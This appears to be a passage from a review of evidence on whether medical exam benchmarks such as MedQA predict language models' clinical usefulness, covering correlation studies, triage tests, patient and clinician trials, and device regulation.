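Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, looked for the same relationship in much more data. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies that each tested at least three models on a clinical task. For each task, they compared how the models ranked on it with how they ranked on MedQA and other tests. The average rank correlation with MedQA was 0.59, the highest of any test they examined.

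| Type of clinical task | Number of tasks | Average correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients' questions | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management of a patient | 14 | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 |

We would expect this order from MedQA's content. Its questions test knowledge, diagnosis and some treatment, so its scores best predict performance on those tasks. They poorly predict how well a model finds the right facts in a long document, because that is a different skill.

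Two-thirds of these results came from multiple-choice questions, and many of the tasks used board exams or quizzes, so Kim and Yoon are too generous in calling the results real-world clinical performance. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with tasks based on board exams but 0.54 with those based on written patient cases. A correlation between two exams is weak evidence about clinical work. But on the 25 tasks where people rated the models' answers, the average correlation was 0.55, only slightly below the 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks, so the relationship isn't just the result of comparing one exam with another.

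The figures for individual types of task are rough. The studies tested an average of only 3.6 models per task, and a random ordering of three models matches the MedQA ranking one time in six. Kim and Yoon also estimated about 42% of the medical test scores because nobody had published them. Their search ended in January 2025, so it largely missed models trained to reason step by step.

The results also raise doubt about what MedQA measures. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had an average correlation of 0.54 with the clinical tasks, and HumanEval, a programming test, had 0.52. Scores on maths problems would have predicted the rankings almost as well as scores on medical exam questions. MedQA scores also correlated slightly more strongly with general tests (0.87) than with other medical tests (0.81).

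This is probably because developers improve many abilities at once. A newer, larger model usually knows more medicine, writes better programs and makes fewer mistakes in arithmetic, so it will score higher than an older, smaller one on almost any hard test. Much of MedQA's correlation with clinical tasks may therefore come from general ability. That is a problem for a developer who wants to show that training on medical texts has made a model better at medicine, but not for someone who only wants to screen out weak models.

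### Questions that people and models find hard

Another way to check construct validity is to compare which questions are hard for people and for models. If an exam measures the same ability in both, the questions that many people get wrong should generally be the ones that models get wrong.

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training. The four separate exams, for medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, had 839 valid four-choice questions in total. The study tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), each with two prompts, making twelve set-ups.

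The best set-up, GPT-5.2 at high effort, answered 795 questions correctly (94.8%). On the medical exam it missed one of 203 questions, while the average candidate scored 65.3%. The models came out before the exams, so they are unlikely to have memorised the questions, although García-Hidalgo and colleagues caution that the dates alone don't prove this. The models may still have seen similar questions from earlier years.

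For each question, the researchers then calculated the share of candidates and the share of set-ups that answered correctly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.40, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.45. Questions that candidates found hard were somewhat harder for the models too, but the agreement was far from complete.

Some of the disagreement must come from the models' high scores. All twelve set-ups were right on 668 of the 828 questions with complete data, so the questions differed little in how hard they were for the models. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen if people and models found the same questions hard but the models were uniformly better. The simulated correlation was 0.63, well above the observed 0.40. The simulation also predicted that all twelve set-ups but fewer than half of the candidates would be right on about 51 questions, whereas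 the actual number was 147.

One plausible explanation is that many exam questions are hard for people because they depend on an obscure fact, which a model trained on much of the world's medical text can easily recall. But models did worse on questions with an image than on other questions that candidates found equally hard, even when the researchers gave the models the image.

The models' mistakes resembled people's. In about 64% of their wrong answers, the models chose the distractor most popular with human candidates, which is almost exactly the rate expected if they picked among the wrong choices in the same proportions as people do.

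The twelve set-ups use only four models from two companies, and each answered the exam once. These limits affect the exact figure more than the general finding, because the correlation stayed between 0.31 (with GPT-5.2 alone) and 0.40 whichever set-ups the researchers chose.

This weakens comparisons with human candidates, though, as García-Hidalgo and colleagues say, it isn't evidence that the models would do badly with patients. A young doctor who knows the obscure facts has usually mastered the common ones and spent years on the wards. A model can answer questions about obscure facts without having done either, so a score like a top candidate's isn't a reason to expect similar judgment.

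### From single questions to whole cases

Patients usually need several correct decisions in a row. A doctor has to choose the right test, interpret it, make the diagnosis and pick a treatment, and one mistake can undo the rest. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the probability that it gets all n questions in a case right is

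pⁿ

A model that answers 90% of questions correctly would complete only about 59% of five-question cases without a mistake (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

The share of cases in which the model gets every question right depends on how its mistakes are spread. It would be 90% if the mistakes all fell in the same few cases, but only 50% if no case contained more than one mistake.

In *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026) tested four models in September 2025 on 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam. Each case has two to four questions about the same patient, for a total of 473 questions. They counted a case as passed only if the model answered every question correctly, and they also calculated what the pass rate would be if mistakes were independent of each other.

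| Model | Questions correct (%) | Cases passed (%) | Expected if mistakes are independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9 | 79.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.6 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8 | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The models passed about as many cases as they would if their mistakes were independent, or slightly more. For example, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered 74.4% of the questions correctly, which should give a pass rate of about 48%, and it passed 48.1% of the cases. The drop from questions to cases therefore comes mostly from grouping several questions into each case and isn't evidence of a separate weakness in handling longer cases. Cha and colleagues also found that the drop is larger for cases with more questions and smaller for larger models, but independent mistakes would produce both patterns.

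The ranking was the same for questions and for whole cases, but this is weak evidence that exam scores predict clinical performance because both figures come from the same answers.

The experiment also didn't test how the model continues from its own earlier answers, because Cha and colleagues asked each question in a new conversation. A physician judged that later questions depended on earlier ones in 156 of the 189 cases. In a real consultation, a wrong diagnosis would probably lead to the wrong treatment as well, although a model that sees an unexpected test result may notice its mistake and correct it. Asking all of a case's questions in one conversation would show which happens more often.

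The formula is one reason to care about small differences between very good models. A model that is right 95% of the time would answer every question correctly in 77% of five-question cases, and one that is right 97% of the time would do so in 86%. But this matters only if the two-point difference is real and carries over to clinical decisions, and MedQA scores can't establish either for models so close to the maximum.

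### General chatbots and tools made for doctors

If exam scores predict clinical performance, models should rank in roughly the same order when they write an answer as when they choose one from a list. Several recent studies make it possible to check this.

OpenAI's HealthBench, the best-known test of written answers, contains 5,000 realistic conversations between a model and a patient or health professional. The tested model writes the next reply, and a model judge grades it against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. This is closer to everyday use than MedQA, but the model writes only one reply and can't follow up on what the person says next. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) points out that the criteria reward exhaustive, cautious answers, which may not be what a busy doctor wants.

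*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) used MedQA and HealthBench to compare general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that answer doctors' questions from medical literature. The general models did better on these automated tests. The published *Peer Review File* shows that a reviewer objected to the first version because OpenAI had made HealthBench as well as one of the top models and the only judge.

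Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding a test with human raters. They took 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into a GPT model during routine care. Twelve American physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

| System | Average rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
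| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

In this study, the automated tests and all twelve physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. The differences within each group weren't statistically significant. GPT-5 led the automated evaluation in the first version of the study, and Gemini had the highest average score from the physicians, but neither lead is a good reason to prefer one model over the other.

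The comparison may favour the general models. The queries came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT model, so they may be of a kind that such models answer well. The researchers also used the general models through a programming interface but the clinical tools through a browser, where hidden settings may limit the length of answers. They didn't compare the quality of citations, although doctors use OpenEvidence and UpToDate partly to find and check sources. Another reviewer mentioned NOHARM, a safety test on which a specialised medical model narrowly beat the best general one.

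### MedHELM's wider range of tasks

MedHELM covers much more of a hospital's work. With the help of 29 clinicians, its developers listed 121 tasks in five areas: clinical decisions, clinical notes, communication with patients, research and administration. They then assembled 37 tests, including MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, to represent these tasks. Many of the tasks have no test of their own.

The researchers ran nine models from 2024 and early 2025 and calculated how often each one outscored another on the same test. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each won 66% of their comparisons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each won 63%, and GPT-4o won 58%. Llama 3.3 won 30% and Gemini 1.5 Pro won 23%.

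The exam results partly agreed with the other results. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were among the leaders on both exam-style questions and writing clinical notes. GPT-4o was among the leaders on the exam-style questions but not on the notes, and the reverse was true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers conclude that exam-style questions don't fully capture the differences between models.

Scores also varied by type of work. All nine models scored higher on clinical notes (0.74 to 0.85 out of 1) than on administration (0.53 to 0.63). They had particular trouble calculating medical values, searching patient databases and assigning billing codes. A hospital could not detect any of these weaknesses from a high MedQA score.

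Three language models rated the written answers. Their ratings agreed modestly with clinicians' ratings (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the clinicians agreed with one another no better (0.43). When experts disagree this much about what makes a good note, no exam could predict the ratings very closely.

### Medmarks and the order at the top

Of these comparisons, *Medmarks* covers the most recent models. It divides its 30 tests into tasks with a checkable answer, many of them multiple-choice, and open-ended tasks graded by language models. The open-ended group includes HealthBench and difficult diagnostic cases. Eight models appear both among the twelve best set-ups on the checkable tasks and in the open-ended ranking. The table ranks these eight against each other.

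| Model | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6 | 5 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8 | 4 |

For these eight models, the two rankings have a rank correlation of −0.14, so a model's place on the checkable tasks does not help predict its place on the open-ended ones. The open-ended ranking also includes four models that did worse on the checkable tasks, and three of them took the bottom three places. With all twelve models, the correlation rises to about 0.5.

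The model judges may have influenced the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini graded nearly all of the open-ended tests, usually together with a model from Google or xAI, and all three OpenAI models in the table ranked the same or higher on the open-ended tasks. A judge may give higher scores to answers written in the style of its own developer's models. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Baichuan-M3, a medical model from a different company, also rose from seventh to third.

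### Strong, weak and closely matched models

A correlation of about 0.5 among twelve models and none among the top eight is a common pattern in testing. Height is a useful predictor of success at basketball in the general population but a much poorer one among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the correlation is R across all models, and u is the spread of exam scores in a smaller group divided by the spread among all models, then the expected correlation within the group is

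r = uR ÷ √(1 − R² + u²R²)

With R = 0.6 and a group whose scores are a quarter as spread out, r is about 0.18. The formula assumes that clinical performance rises steadily with exam scores and varies by the same amount around that trend at every score. These assumptions are only roughly true, but the top four models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study were within 0.7 points of one another on MedQA, while all fourteen spanned 27 points. This makes u so small for the top four that their order on MedQA is almost useless for predicting their clinical performance.

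A large difference in scores is much more informative than a small one. If one model scores 95% on MedQA and another 67%, the first will probably be better at answering clinical questions, making diagnoses and recommending treatment. Kim and Yoon's correlations of 0.70 to 0.80 support this, although many of their tasks resembled exams. The difference is a less reliable guide to how well the models manage a patient over time or answer patients' questions, and a poor guide to how well they extract information from records.

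A model with a low exam score may still be useful for some tasks. MedHELM also tested three small models that scored 19% to 41% on MedBullets and almost zero on medical calculations, but did reasonably well on some writing tasks. A hospital that needs a small model to draft summaries on its own computers should test it on summaries before rejecting it for its exam results.

Even if exam scores correlated perfectly with clinical performance, they could only be used to rank models. A model that scores 95% on MedQA wouldn't necessarily make the right decision for 95% of patients. In Alaa and colleagues' experiment, six of the seven models scored at least 15 points lower on hospital cases than on the exam, and the seventh, Llama 3, scored 6 points lower. Only trials with human users can show whether patients or doctors make better decisions with a model's help.

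A hospital can learn more by testing its shortlisted models on its own past cases. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals also publish how closely the results match the models' scores on each public test, without sharing the patient records. If many hospitals did this with current models, researchers would have the kind of evidence about exam scores that Norcini and colleagues had for doctors.

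## What happens when patients and clinicians use the model?

The test question about the man with painful urination gives the model what someone has already learned by asking about his sex life, examining him and testing his urine. If he asked the model from home, he might type only that it burns when he urinates and that he has diabetes. He may not think his trip to Cancun matters, or may not want to mention it.

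A real user has to choose what to tell the model, notice what is missing, and decide whether to follow the advice. Exam questions leave out these tasks, so researchers have to test the model and its users together to find out how well people do them.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a test at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

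Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's.

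The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition, both on its own and in conversation with participants, and how often it chose the right level of care on its own.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone (%) | Relevant condition, in conversation (%) | Right level of care, alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
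| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which would be a rate of about 47% if the model groups averaged about a third. Participants chose the right level of care about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between model users and the control group.

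Information was lost both before and after the models gave their advice. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only 69% when a participant described it, a drop of about 26 points. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers, which lowered the rate by at least another 34 points.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

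In one pair of conversations, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the person sent to emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign that a doctor would have asked the other person about.

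To see whether an exam would have predicted these problems, the researchers tested the models on 236 MedQA questions that mention conditions relevant to the scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's score on these questions was higher than participants' score for naming conditions, and in 26 it was higher than their score for choosing the level of care. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The models' scores on the questions were largely uncorrelated with their users' scores.

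The gap between the scores is convincing, but the lack of correlation is weaker evidence. Some scenarios had few matching questions, with ten for bleeding around the brain and six for tinnitus. A score of 80% on ten questions has a margin of error of about 25 points, and errors that large could hide a real correlation. With only three models, the study can't show whether people generally get better help from models with higher exam scores.

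Simulated patients were not a good substitute for real ones. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Its results for each scenario also didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard.

The participants were paid volunteers with no real symptoms, so they may have taken less care than someone in pain, but that applies equally to the control group. A bigger limitation is that all three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but their higher exam scores don't show that they do.

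### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well it judged urgency (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Their 60 cases came from 30 scenarios, each written once with test results and once without. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

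The researchers ran every case under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark that played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
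- D: go to the emergency department now

Half of the cases had a single correct level. ChatGPT Health chose it 93% of the time for level B and 77% for level C, but only 35% for level A, where it usually advised more care than necessary. For emergencies, it was right 48% of the time and otherwise advised too little care.

The 52% comes from 33 of 64 responses, which cover only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people who lack insulin). The researchers also tested four classic emergencies outside the main set of 960 responses. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health advised too little care.

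| Emergency | With test results | Without test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six illnesses, the failure rate is 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% measures how often ChatGPT Health would miss an emergency in general, because both depend on which few illnesses the researchers chose. Running a case 16 times with small changes also adds much less information than running 16 different cases.

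The asthma result is still worrying. In the version with test results, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The patient's oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was high, which the researchers describe as signs of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

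The test also found a problem that an ordinary exam score couldn't show. In one case, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. All 16 responses included a message directing the patient to crisis support when the case had no test results, but none did when the case had them.

According to the study's log, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5-mini. That model scored 94.4% on MedQA in the ReMedQA experiments, but this high score did not predict the asthma errors. Knowing that a patient has asthma is not enough to decide whether they should go to hospital tonight.

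### Objections to the triage test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was misleading about how ChatGPT performs in the real world. In a reply to Medical Economics, the company said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It added that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still working on safety before a wider release.

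The prompt did rule out such a conversation, because it told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much these instructions matter. In their first study, they wrote an asthma case and gave it to five models, 25 times with a required letter choice and 25 times with a free-text answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department by letter but recommended emergency care all 25 times in free text. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times by letter and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times, and both did so all 25 times in free text. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

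This seems to support OpenAI, but the second study does not. It tested six models on the original 60 cases, with the original prompt and with messages rewritten to sound like a patient.

| Message and answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases (%) | Too little care, four emergency cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8 | 17 |
| Patient's words, free text | 78.7 | 50 |
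| Patient's words, one letter | 84.4 | 21 |

With free-text answers, the models did slightly worse overall and appeared to miss far more emergencies. In every apparent miss, the model had advised getting care the same day. The scale has no same-day level, so the two model judges had to choose between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", and they chose the former. Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a further check or symptom showed it was needed, which a single letter can't express. The size and direction of the answer format's effect also depend on the model, as *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026) found with smaller models.

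Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia. Their results show that 52% is not a stable measure of how often leading models miss emergencies, but not that ChatGPT Health is safe. Both teams used single messages, so neither tested OpenAI's main claim, that follow-up questions would have prevented the errors. The Oxford study allowed follow-up questions, and its participants still did badly, although they used older models.

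### Clinicians in Nairobi

The best evidence that a language model can help in real care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while the clinical officer fills in the patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but makes all the decisions.

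*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic to the two groups. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to then rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

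OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The raters saw only the written record, so a clinician who only wrote better notes could seem to have given better care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

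In AI Consult's first month, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was much smaller, at 4.3%, and compatible with no effect. Clinicians were ignoring many red warnings, and slow software delayed the feedback. Penda made the system faster, had colleagues coach one another and showed clinicians how often they left serious warnings unresolved. In the AI group, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. The two estimates for treatment errors are too imprecise to prove that the tool became more effective, but clinicians' behaviour clearly changed, while GPT-4o's medical knowledge presumably stayed the same.

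Penda also prioritized speed over the best possible reasoning. Reasoning models can do better on difficult health questions, but an answer is of little use if it arrives after the patient has left for the pharmacy. A slower model with a higher exam score could therefore have helped less.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers took part, half of them with AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

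Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. Some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not significant. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

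Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the documented care better in the AI group. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high as in the other group, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Better decisions may have had little effect on the main outcome because most patients in both groups did well anyway. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

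They also had experts review 1,000 red warnings. The experts rated the advice mostly or definitely safe in 918 cases and to some degree unsafe in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 634 of those, the experts had rated the advice safe, so the usual problem was probably that clinicians didn't fully follow safe advice.

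GPT-4o's MedQA score, about 88% in the AfriMed-QA study, would not have predicted these results. People at home got no benefit from the model. Clinical officers using a different version of it made fewer errors in their records, but it remains uncertain whether their patients recovered any better.

### When doctors follow wrong advice

Trusting the model too much is also a problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 16 questions each, first unaided and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Corrections outnumbered new errors by nearly five to one, which works out to about 110 wrong answers corrected and about 22 right answers changed to wrong ones.

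This is a clear overall gain, and the model's knowledge must have contributed to it. A model that knew less medicine would have corrected fewer answers and probably made more correct answers wrong. An exam score may therefore be more informative about this kind of use, in which a trained person asks a well-defined question and can check the reply. But it doesn't measure how often doctors will accept the model's mistakes. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes other studies in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even when they could have detected the error, and made worse decisions than they would have without AI.

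### Is it the model's fault?

Defenders of exam scores can argue that the models had the necessary medical knowledge. In the Oxford study, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given all the facts. Users left out symptoms and ignored good suggestions, so the remedy might be a better interface or better-informed users. Coaching and faster software changed how Penda's clinicians responded to the same model, which supports this view.

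This explanation is right about the diagnoses in the Oxford study, but it doesn't account for all the failures. Even with the full scenario, the three models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average. ChatGPT Health had the asthma patient's test results and still usually got the urgency wrong. Some of the Oxford conversations also went wrong because of the model. In one, the model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and gave the Australian emergency number.

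It is also unfair to blame patients for leaving things out, because they can't know which symptoms matter. This is why medical schools teach students to take a history. A model that advises the public needs the same skill, which MedQA can't test because its questions supply the history.

In all of these cases, the exam score still shows fairly well that a model can name a disease when someone else has collected the facts, but it is not evidence that people will be better off using the model.

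Multiple-choice tests can expose dangerous errors. The ChatGPT Health test, which had four choices and was scored by accuracy, exposed one about asthma because its questions concerned the decision that users face. Developers could write many more questions of this kind, with a same-day option and a wider range of emergencies, but they would still need to test how the model performs with real users.

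### What counts as evidence of safety?

A system is ready to deploy when there is evidence that it is safe and useful for its intended users in its intended setting. Medical-device law in the US, the EU and the UK also starts from intended use, which is largely what the maker says the product is for.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended under normal conditions of use. It also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, taking into account users' knowledge and training. A company that sells a symptom checker to the public therefore can't simply blame patients for describing their symptoms badly. The EU's AI Act, which is being phased in, adds requirements for many medical devices that use AI. One is human oversight, which includes making users aware that they may rely on the system too much.

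British device rules, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces, also require evidence for the intended purpose. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices by comparing them with similar products already on the market, and asks for more evidence when a device is new or risky. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, they can check the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. Handler reports that the FDA has signalled lighter oversight of some decision-support software, which leaves developers and health systems more responsible for showing that it works.

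Passing a medical exam isn't sufficient evidence of safety under any of these rules. A developer could submit a MedQA score as background on the model's medical knowledge, but MedQA doesn't test the model with its intended users. A general chatbot can also fall outside device law if its maker doesn't present it as a tool for diagnosis or treatment. The public may then have little evidence beyond the test results the company chooses to publish.

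McKinney and colleagues describe a sequence of evidence that runs from tests on existing data, through silent use with real patients, to a randomised comparison with routine care. In silent use, the model runs during real visits but nobody there sees its output, so researchers can check its advice without putting patients at risk.

Penda's staff first audited 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used that version in only about 60% of visits, so Penda redesigned it to run automatically. During the first study, the tool also ran silently for the control group, which showed what warnings those clinicians would have received. The randomised trial came last.

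This evidence applies to trained clinical officers in a private urban network that already audits its care closely. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is ready to advise patients directly, even in Nairobi, and it may not hold for a newer model. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy, and a higher exam score would be a good reason to try a new one. But the new model might respond more slowly or raise more false alarms, so Penda would be wise to test it first without showing its advice to clinicians.

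## Is accuracy a sound first step before richer evaluation?

Researchers usually defend accuracy as a first screen, and few still argue that a high exam score makes a model safe for patients. Developers and hospitals have dozens of models to choose from and little money for clinical studies, so they need a cheap way to drop the weak ones early. Qiao Jin argues that a model that can't reach 60% on MedQA shouldn't be considered for clinical evaluation at all, just as a medical student who fails the licensing exam can't practise. Jin also wants harder question sets to replace saturated ones, because developers will still need a quick check.

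Several critics of exam scores accept part of this defence. Cocchieri and colleagues call multiple-choice testing a practical screening tool and a necessary but insufficient basis for assessing medical knowledge. McKinney and colleagues grant that it gives an "early signal", though more about factual recall than about usefulness in practice. Alaa and colleagues expect public test sets to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models and reproduce results, because studying clinical usefulness usually requires putting the model inside a health system, which most researchers can't do.

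Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer argued in *NEJM AI* in February 2025 that it was time to "bench" the medical exam benchmark. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they consider the exams a distraction. The exams don't capture complex cases or the variety of clinical tasks, and they leave out the knowledge of nurses and other staff because they are based on what physicians know. Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the magazine that researchers use exams because they are the "lowest hanging fruit", and that people are now trying the systems on real patients because of hopes based on exam scores. She would rather build tests from interviews with clinicians, the questions people type during pilot projects, and hospitals' records of how they use the models.

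Doctors with higher licensing scores have somewhat lower patient mortality, so Raji's further claim that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how real doctors perform is too strong. But Raji's main complaint, that exams are very different from the intended use, is correct.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Raji is one of Alaa's co-authors, and in their joint paper, they point out that the proposed replacements, such as simulated conversations with patients, are also constructed tests. Someone would have to check that these predict clinical performance too. Nananukul and Kejriwal say explicitly that they would not retire the exams, but they want researchers to withhold the answer choices, accept more than one defensible answer and give a model's reasoning as much weight as its final answer. Whether accuracy should come first therefore depends on its practical advantages.

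### Low cost

Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $60.60 to have twelve models answer 3,076 questions each. The cost per model ranged from 16 cents for Llama 3.1 8B to $20.03 for MedGemma 27B, and the average answer cost about a sixth of a cent.

Having physicians grade answers costs far more. The *Peer Review File* describes the comparison of general chatbots with tools made for doctors, in which twelve physicians produced 1,800 ratings of answers to 100 queries. At three minutes per rating and $150 an hour, that would take 90 hours and cost $13,500. Grading the 30,912 open-ended answers in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study at two minutes each would take about 1,030 hours and cost around $155,000. These times and the hourly rate are assumptions, but physicians would still cost more under any reasonable ones.

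However, the saving comes from automatic marking, not from the answer choices, so cost is a good reason to begin with an automatic test but a weak reason to make it multiple choice. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent $18.85 on having the same models answer 2,576 questions without choices. That excludes the fee for the model judge, but even if judging cost ten times as much as answering, the total would be about $207.

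### No need for a judge

A better argument for fixed choices is that a simple program can mark the answers. McKinney and colleagues warn that a language model marking free-text answers can strongly favor those from its own family of models. They recommend using a judge from a different family and having people check a sample of its verdicts. Even then, the result depends on how the answers are marked. Two teams' MedQA scores for GPT-OSS 120B differed by more than 20 points without choices but nearly agreed when choices were given.

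This advantage has limits, because someone still had to decide the answer key and a program can misread a model's reply. But when a multiple-choice result looks odd, anyone can compare the replies with the key to find out why, while a dispute over whether a judge was too lenient takes a clinician to settle.

### Comparison over time

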